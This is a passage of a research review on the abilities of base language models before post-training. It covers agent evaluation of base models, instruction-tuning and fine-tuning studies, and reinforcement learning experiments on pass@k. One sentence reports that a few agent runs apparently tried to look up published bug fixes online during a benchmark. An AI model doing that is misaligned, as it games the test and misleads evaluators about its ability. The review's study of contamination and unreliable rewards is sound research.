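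Until recently, researchers rarely gave base models agentic tasks, because ordinary agent software expects a model that follows instructions and writes tool requests in a fixed format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that even chat-formatted prompts made a small Qwen3 base model produce gibberish, while plain-text prompts worked. In *ContractBench*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reuse things like expiring web links exactly and on time. With a standard tool-call protocol, every base model they tried scored 0%, including Qwen3.5 9B, whose post-trained version scored 56.6%.

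### Running base models as agents

In October 2026, Qin, Huang and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, which introduces a way around this problem. Their method, ASAP, treats an agent's work as a document for the base model to continue, with no chat template or system prompt.

The document looks like an annotated log of someone working at a command line. Each step starts with a Markdown heading for the reasoning, followed by a command between XML tags. The scaffold adds the command's output between another pair of tags. A run ends when the model submits its work, gets stuck in a loop or reaches 30 steps.

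The document opens with the first three steps of a post-trained model's run at the same task. These steps show the format and often some of the surroundings, such as the layout of the code. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't give away the solution, and stopped at three because some longer openings revealed parts of the fix.

The scaffold also handles two common failures. If the model submits before it has edited any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission once and adds a hint that an edit is needed. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold suppresses the repeat and adds a hint to try a different approach. Each hint appears at most once per run, and neither is specific to the task.

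Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each task of three benchmarks:

- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and the report, and its changes have to pass the project's tests.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.1** has difficult tasks at a command line, in areas such as scientific computing and cybersecurity.
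- **BrowseComp-Plus** has research questions with hard-to-find answers, which the agent has to track down in a fixed collection of documents.

For SWE-bench Verified they used two open-source scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. All figures are percentages:

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent, pass@1 | Same, pass@8 | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass@1 | BrowseComp-Plus, pass@1 |
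|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |

The best base models fixed well over a third of the problems on a single attempt, before any post-training. Model size predicted the results poorly. For example, Qwen3.5 9B scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified than the larger Qwen3 30B from the previous generation.

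The eight runs also show that success rates varied widely between tasks. MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4% of the 500 tasks at least once and 82 of them every time. If it had had the same 37.7% chance on every task, it would have solved about 98% at least once and practically none every time. Qwen3 30B solved 24.2% at least once but none in all eight runs.

The format of the log strongly affected how many tasks the models solved. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5 35B solved 4.3% when the whole log was in JSON, a strict data format common in tool-use protocols. It solved 21.7% with Markdown, 27.0% with XML and 33.0% with Markdown and XML combined. MiMo-V2.5 went from 14.7% with JSON to 42.0% with the combination. Testing only with JSON would have made Qwen3.5 35B appear to have almost no agentic ability.

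The three opening steps made less difference. Qwen3.5 35B solved 24% of the sample without them and 33% with them, and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28% and 42%. Some of that gain may come from help with the task itself, because the borrowed steps sometimes include inspecting relevant files. Taking the opening steps from a different model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

The researchers also checked whether the models had looked up the published fixes online. Only 17 of 24,000 runs showed signs of an attempt. This check can't detect whether a model memorised the fixes in pretraining, which is a real possibility because the projects are public.

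### What changed during one pretraining run

Qin and colleagues had also trained their own 30-billion-parameter model, so they could test it at several points during base training. The first stage used general text. The second used a higher-quality mixture with questions, answers and instructions, but no agent trajectories. The third added trajectories and lengthened the training context from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Two later stages kept the trajectories and lengthened the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

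The model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt after the second stage and 27.30% after the third. The last two stages raised this only to 30.65%.

The logs show that during the second stage the model mostly learned to keep to the format. The share of its turns that the scaffold could read rose from 89% to 99%, and valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but only 36% of its runs ended with a usable change to the code. During the third stage it learned to use the tools to make progress. The share of runs ending with a usable change rose to 64%, and the model got into fewer repetitive loops and tested its work more often.

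The trajectory data may not explain the whole jump, because the third stage also brought a longer context and more training. An agent run fills up with file contents and command output and can exceed 8,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues used a standard method to stretch the second-stage model's context at test time, but a model that has never trained on long documents may still fail to use a file it read 20 steps earlier. Separating these causes would require training one copy of the model on long ordinary documents and another on trajectories with the old context length. Controlled experiments that add agent data to pretraining come closer to doing this.

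Some of these changes barely showed up in conventional benchmark scores. Over the last third of the third stage, the model's average on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09 points, while its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 4.35.

### Base models beside their post-trained versions

For two of the six models, Qin and colleagues compared the base model's runs with those of the post-trained version on SWE-bench Verified (all figures are percentages):

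| | Qwen3.5 35B, base | Qwen3.5 35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task, single attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Tested its own work | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

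The base models already ran tests in most attempts, but they often failed to respond to a failed test with another edit, or to finish and submit. MiMo-V2.5 is the clearest case. On the 100-task sample, its base version changed no code in a third of its runs, but when it did change code, the change was correct 63% of the time. If it had been equally accurate in the remaining runs, it would have solved about 63% of the tasks instead of 42%. That estimate is probably too high, since the model may have stalled on the harder tasks, but it suggests that much of the gap was a failure to finish.

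Post-trained Qwen3.5 35B solved fewer tasks in one attempt than its base version solved at least once in eight. This is consistent with the elicitation account, in which post-training mainly makes existing successes more reliable. Post-trained MiMo-V2.5 fits that account less clearly, because it solved 74.0% of tasks in one attempt, while its base version solved only 59.4% at least once in eight attempts. Either the base model's successes on the remaining tasks were too rare to appear in eight attempts, or post-training added abilities the base model lacked. Reinforcement learning researchers have examined this question using far more attempts.

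The base models had ASAP's format, opening steps and hints, while the post-trained models used the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. The differences in the table therefore reflect both post-training and the test method, and the size of each effect is unknown.

Qin and colleagues held post-training constant by fine-tuning four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples, then ran them all with SWE-agent. The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them shrank. Qwen3 30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6%, while Qwen3.5 35B rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%. Because the experiment covered only four models, two of them nearly tied, it is weak evidence that ASAP scores predict results after post-training.

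### Cheaper proxies

Full agent tests are expensive. A SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or nearly $600 for all 500 tasks, and a developer may want to test many checkpoints. Two groups have looked for cheaper substitutes.

A year before ASAP, several of the same researchers wrote that end-to-end agent tests of base models were not feasible. Their benchmark, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), instead uses 5,982 questions made from successful agent runs. In a typical question, the model sees the task and the first few steps, then chooses the best next plan from a list or writes the next command. Other questions test a narrower skill, such as finding the faulty lines in a file.

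Qin, Xi and colleagues built APTBench because ordinary benchmarks of base models were poor predictors of agent performance after post-training. Six models with nearly identical scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. The base models' APTBench scores tracked the later agent results much more closely than their MMLU scores did. Among small models, Qwen3 4B averaged 38.8 on APTBench's software questions and SmolLM3 3B averaged 24.3. The researchers attribute such gaps to agent-oriented pretraining data, although the models also differ in other ways.

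Questions like these are still sensitive to format. GLM-4.5 scored exactly 0 at writing the next command in a bug fix, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27. The scoring required an exact match, so GLM-4.5 probably made a consistent formatting error rather than lacking the skill completely. APTBench also starts the model in the middle of a run that is going well, so it doesn't test whether the model would have reached that point by itself or recovered from its own mistakes.

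Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted models' scores on four agent benchmarks from their results on non-agentic questions. They drew the questions from 19 benchmarks, which contain nearly 60,000 questions on subjects such as coding, planning and following instructions. For each agent benchmark, they selected questions on which models' results correlated with their agent scores, and fitted a weighted sum of those results to predict the score. They tested the method on 14 models, predicting each model's score from data on the other 13. With 100 questions, the average error was under 4 percentage points, at about a hundredth of the cost of running the agent benchmark.

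A small set of questions can predict well even when the average over a whole benchmark doesn't, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the weak correlations that motivated APTBench. Song and colleagues searched for such a set. With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the models' scores by chance. Leaving out each model in turn guards against this, but doesn't guarantee that the same questions will work for a new kind of model. PACE also predicts scores for models that can already run as agents, so we can learn little from it about what a base model could do.

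### How much "base" models have already seen

Many current base models, like Olmo 3's, were trained on much more than ordinary text, which is the main limit on the recent results. Qin, Xi and colleagues note that some of the base models they tested had agent-oriented pretraining. A high ASAP score may therefore reflect next-token training on records of agents at work.

Some of this exposure may be accidental, because the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It compares davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is uncontaminated.

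The closest result to a clean agent test is the 10.15% from Qin and colleagues' own model before they added trajectories to its training data, but that model had already trained on instructions. Older models are cleaner, but they can't process enough text at once for agent tasks. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is too short for many single source files, let alone a 30-step agent run.

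## Fine-tuning experiments on following instructions and holding a conversation

Prompting can only reveal what a base model can already do, whereas fine-tuning changes the model. But researchers control how much data they train it on. If a small amount of training on some tasks greatly improves performance on different ones, the base model probably already had most of the ability needed for those gains.

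### Training on some tasks and testing on others

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Researchers call this instruction tuning. The team sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested the model on a type they had left out of the training. For example, the model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another was fine-tuned without any examples of that task.

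FLAN, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. The fine-tuning used at most 246 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

FLAN did best on tasks that people naturally phrase as instructions, such as translation and question answering. It beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that already took the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph. The elicitation account predicts this pattern, because a base model needs no extra training to continue a sentence.

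Sanh, Webson and colleagues found similar gains with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They held out four types of task and trained T0 on prompts that 36 contributors had written in varied styles. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. Training on more prompts per dataset also made T0 less sensitive to how a request was phrased.

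A model can score better on a held-out task without following the instruction. Kung and Peng (2023, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*) removed everything except information about the possible answers from the training instructions, and the models did about as well as before. With little training data, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 30% to 43%, but random guessing got 42.6%. Much of the gain on classification tasks may therefore come from learning to give one of the allowed answers.

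### InstructGPT and the requests people make

OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which these datasets covered poorly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore trained GPT-3 on replies that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from customers. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model trained on rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts.

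Contractors preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 when GPT-3 had no examples and 71% when it did. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took about 0.1% as much computing as pretraining, and the full fine-tuning process took under 2%.

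Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. Both did worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' replies. User satisfaction depended more on how closely the examples resembled real requests than on how many there were.

These preferences measure how useful the models were, not how much knowledge they had. On TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing pretraining text into the training reversed only part of the drop.

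InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was over 96% English and contained very little code. But when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts. Asked what a list in a program was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options and InstructGPT gave an explanation, though not a fully correct one. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and didn't measure how often the two models differed in this way. InstructGPT also often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3 could do tasks in other languages and code with careful prompting, so the fine-tuning had probably taught a general habit of answering requests, which carried over to languages and code that the model knew from pretraining.

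### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little fine-tuning would be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 of the replies themselves in a uniform style.

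On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format, of the many it already knows, to use with people. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as an assistant. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to fine-tune it.

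Some of their other experiments are consistent with this. Using up to 16 times as many training examples didn't improve the grades ChatGPT gave a smaller model's replies, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

The LIMA researchers also found that prediction loss was a bad guide to progress during fine-tuning. As training continued, the model's perplexity on unseen forum answers got worse while its replies got better, so they had to choose the final version by hand. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's loss on held-out replies stopped improving after one pass through the data, but people's ratings continued to rise. A model can give more probability to one good way of answering and therefore less to other people's equally good answers.

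### Why so little training is enough

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's replies without the instructions, which had seemed essential to the training. An automatic judge then compared this model with one trained on both the instructions and the replies. The model trained only on replies won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would have meant equal quality. The base model won 2.4% against the same opponent.

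One proposed explanation is that the base model already connects requests with suitable replies but gives all of those replies too little probability to produce them. In a test of this explanation, the base model gave the real reply to a request a higher probability than a good reply to some other request 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 77.4% of the time.

Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a good answer to a different question a probability of 1 in a million. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to text that isn't a reply, such as more requests. If training makes every assistant-like reply 10,000 times more likely relative to other text, the recipe's probability rises to about 91%, while the answer to the different question stays at about 0.1%. The training didn't have to teach the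 model that the recipe matches the request.

Training on a single narrow task also produced broad instruction following. Llama 2 7B won 23.7% of comparisons after fine-tuning only on school mathematics, 22.9% after poems, 16.9% after short Python programs and 14.6% after recipes. The mathematics model used the dataset's notation for similar problems. It answered most other requests in ordinary prose, though it often added the dataset's final-answer marker at the end. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which won only 2.1% of comparisons and answered almost everything with a chess game.

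Hewitt and colleagues suspected that so many kinds of training worked because the necessary change is simple. To check, they left the base model untouched and multiplied its probability for each next token w by a factor from three handwritten rules:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

The rules made the reply more likely to end as it got longer, penalised tokens it had already used, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. For example, "I" and "should" became less likely, because the base model often began mistaken refusals with them. Together, the three rules won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one of them reduced that to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

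The rules contain nothing about any particular request, so the relevance of the replies must have come from the base model. However, the replies weren't very good, and their win rate of 24% was far below parity. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included instructions, but the results were similar for an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instructions in pretraining.

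Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the models' capacity. Hewitt's experiments cast doubt on this idea, because the models had only 7 billion parameters and generalised widely, although on chat requests instead of benchmark tasks.

### What brief fine-tuning fails to add

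If fine-tuning mostly teaches a style of answering, a weak model trained on a strong model's replies should sound more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

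Imitation training did not, however, improve scores on tests with checkable answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, against 31 for ChatGPT. Scores for coding and general knowledge didn't improve either. The model had learned ChatGPT's style, though. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for a base model and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself.

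Training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised the same model's score to 27. A set this small probably didn't contain most of the tested answers, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer briefly. Using a larger base model also improved the results much more than training on extra conversations did.

Imitation has worked much better since then, as Olmo 3 shows, but Olmo 3 used millions of examples and a base model that had already trained on similar material. Gudibande and colleagues had expected broad imitation to need far more data or a better base model.

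#### New facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning can add facts. They asked a Google base model many factual questions, each 170 times with varied prompts and sampling settings. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

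The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With enough repetition it learned them all, but it then did worse on other questions. The researchers summarised the effect on test accuracy, in per cent, with a fitted line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything should score about 36.4%.

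The damage reached facts the model had known well. After brief training on unknown facts alone, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always got right before fine-tuning, but after 50 passes through the data it correctly answered only 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, citing evidence that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also notes that earlier studies mostly mixed different kinds of knowledge and tested only questions answered from memory, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other tasks. Overall, the results support the hypothesis about where facts come from, since short fine-tuning can add them,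 but slowly and with a risk of hallucinations.

#### Better reasoning

Reasoning is harder to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b) for some constant b. If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

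They also sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions into types. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with further training.

In another test, Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on the GSM8K mathematics problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. This helps explain why LIMA's examples had seemed sufficient, since its judges compared replies to open-ended prompts, where good style counts for a lot.

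Some of the gap on GSM8K may come from answer format, since only one of the models had been trained on the benchmark's layout. More fundamentally, fine-tuning may have made the model better at using reasoning abilities it already had, rather than given it new ones. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they take the improvement as evidence that models don't learn all their abilities in pretraining.

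### Conversations with several turns

LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained no conversations, so Zhou and colleagues could test whether skill at single replies carried over to conversation. In 10 live chats, the model referred sensibly to earlier messages, but in six of them it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. After the researchers retrained it with 30 dialogues added, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can't teach much about the world, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had, although the test was small.

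More heavily trained models still had trouble when users revealed a task piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with the full request either given in one message or spread over several turns by a simulated user. Scores were 39% lower on average in the multi-turn version.

The study separately measured a model's performance in its best conversations and the gap between its best and worst ones. The best-case scores fell somewhat, but the gap widened a lot. The models could usually still do the task, but much less reliably, like a base model with a high pass@k and a low pass@1. They often guessed at missing details early, tried to give a complete answer too soon, and then relied on that answer even after new information arrived.

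*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to misunderstanding rather than a lack of ability, noting that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. When the researchers added a component that rewrote the user's messages to clarify their intent, the models recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests they could still solve the tasks. But working out what someone wants from an incomplete request is part of holding a conversation, and post-training had not made the models reliable at it.

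### How much information fine-tuning adds

Part of the dispute comes from vague words like "knowledge" and "style". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) made the idea testable by defining superficial knowledge as what a model can gain through changes to only its final layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. Such changes were enough to make a model's replies safer and less toxic, but the model still scored below the fully aligned version on mathematics and TruthfulQA.

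Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that useful knowledge need not be accessible from the final layer alone. They measure instead how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use model θ

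Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra parameters, so the researchers can compare all three in bits. They use the model itself to compress the prompts and examples.

The starting models were versions of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, another open model, saved before mid-training. On their own, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A method for solving word problems would be very hard to fit into 545 bytes, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. With about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, the model reached 78.4%.

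Other scores took far more information. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best results. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept improving until about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, so post-training had made strong performance much easier to reach. It had also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, although its post-training data included training examples for both benchmarks.

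These figures are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which may take a long search even if the result is a short prompt. The definition doesn't say how short a program must be, or how high the score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this lack of fixed thresholds to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. If a few examples produce a good score and thousands produce a better one, the hypothesis can hold for the lower score and fail for the higher one.

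The results therefore support a weaker claim, that pretraining supplies most of a model's factual knowledge and its ability to tell which reply suits a request, and that the model can then become a competent single-turn assistant with very little added information. The stronger claims, that fine-tuning changes only style and that about 1,000 examples are enough for any task, don't fit the results on reasoning or SmolLM3's slow improvement. None of these studies tested long tasks with tools.

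## Reinforcement learning experiments on what the base model allows

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples can demonstrate abilities that the model lacks. Reinforcement learning (RL) with an automatic check only scores the model's own attempts, so any improvement has to start from something the model already writes at least occasionally. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how far RL can improve a model from that starting point.

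### Why some attempts have to succeed

GRPO, a common RL algorithm of the kind that compares attempts within a group, gives each attempt this score:

A = (r − group average of r) / (group standard deviation of r)

The reward r is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its A is about 2.6 and each failure's A is about −0.4. The model learns nothing from a group with no successes, because every A is then 0.

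*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* works out where RL would ideally end up if the objective includes the same penalty as RLHF. The best possible model would give reply y this probability:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. If β is 0.1, each correct reply becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the wrong ones. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would end up right 96% of the time, while one that was right once in a million would reach only 2%. The first model would seem to have learned a new skill, although RL had only reweighted replies it could already write.

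The formula leaves out the search for correct replies, which training can find only by sampling.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether RL adds anything new. It compares base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with RL on mathematics problems, giving both many attempts at each test problem.

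The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In one training run, the percentage of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the percentage solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

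Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%. The real success rates changed similarly. After RL, more problems had rates near 100% or exactly zero, and fewer had low but nonzero rates.

A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that the models solved least often. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On the much harder AIME, the same was true of five out of six problems, excluding one unclear case. The starting models also overtook the RL-trained ones in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck, though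 these starting models had already been through some post-training.

The researchers also measured how well a base model predicted solutions written by its RL-trained version. It predicted them about as well as the more typical of its own solutions, which suggests that it could have generated them itself. This test covered only two problems.

Distillation here means fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. Unlike reinforcement learning, it raised the success rate at every number of attempts, probably because a distilled model learns from solutions it didn't have to find on its own.

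Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit of what current RL can achieve. To check other explanations, they sampled more randomly from the RL-trained model and tried training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, but neither closed the gap. They left open whether much longer training or practice at tasks with many steps would raise the limit.

### Longer training and new combinations

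*ProRL* (2025) tried longer RL training. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, chose a task that let them control what the model knew before RL. The task used functions that each turned one string of characters into another. The model first learned single functions through next-token training. RL then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying one function after another.

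After RL, the model could combine functions it had not practised together, and could apply more than two in a row. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

When Yuan and colleagues used RL only on single functions, the model got better at those but couldn't combine them, so the RL problems had to include combinations. They also argue that the apparent limit on RL shows up only in tasks that the base model can already solve fairly often with repeated attempts, where pass@k has little room to rise.

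Other studies also found that training on single skills isn't enough for problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached more than 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after RL, but nearly always failed when a problem needed two of these skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while single-skill training might not prepare a model for combined tasks.

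Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL taught models to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to use tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to have trouble with some lopsided ones.

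*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter requirement than Yuan and colleagues did. Its problems were chains of algebra exercises in which each answer fed into the next. When fine-tuning included chains of two exercises, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, RL achieved nothing, even though the model could do each exercise separately.

RL can also go a long time without visible progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming problems that the starting models failed to solve even with many attempts. Training failed on some families, but on others the reward stayed near zero for a long time before accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. A model whose reward is near zero may still succeed occasionally, and a long training run gives it far more chances to do so than a test does.

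### Gains from meaningless rewards

A model's score can rise even when the reward is unrelated to the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math 7B received random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

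One proposed cause is that many RL algorithms limit how much a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already tended to write. For this Qwen model, that included reasoning in the style of code, which may have helped it with mathematics.

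Another possibility is that the test was in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination.

These explanations remain in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains in models from other families and concluded that the limit's effect was too small to matter.

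*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) assigned rewards by coin toss and replaced the problems with random tokens. The effects of training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the random tokens. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour by itself, and that some random updates then reinforce it.

These results weaken any claim about RL based on one model's rising score on an old benchmark. To show that the model learned something from the reward, researchers need to compare training on that reward with training on a random one, ideally using test problems published after the model's training.

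### Shortcuts the base model almost never wrote

Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial language so that they could check every step a model wrote. It has 20 symbols and a list of rules, such as one that lets dff shrink to b. They trained a small network to predict random sequences of steps that followed the rules. They then used RL to reward it for shrinking a long string to a particular symbol.

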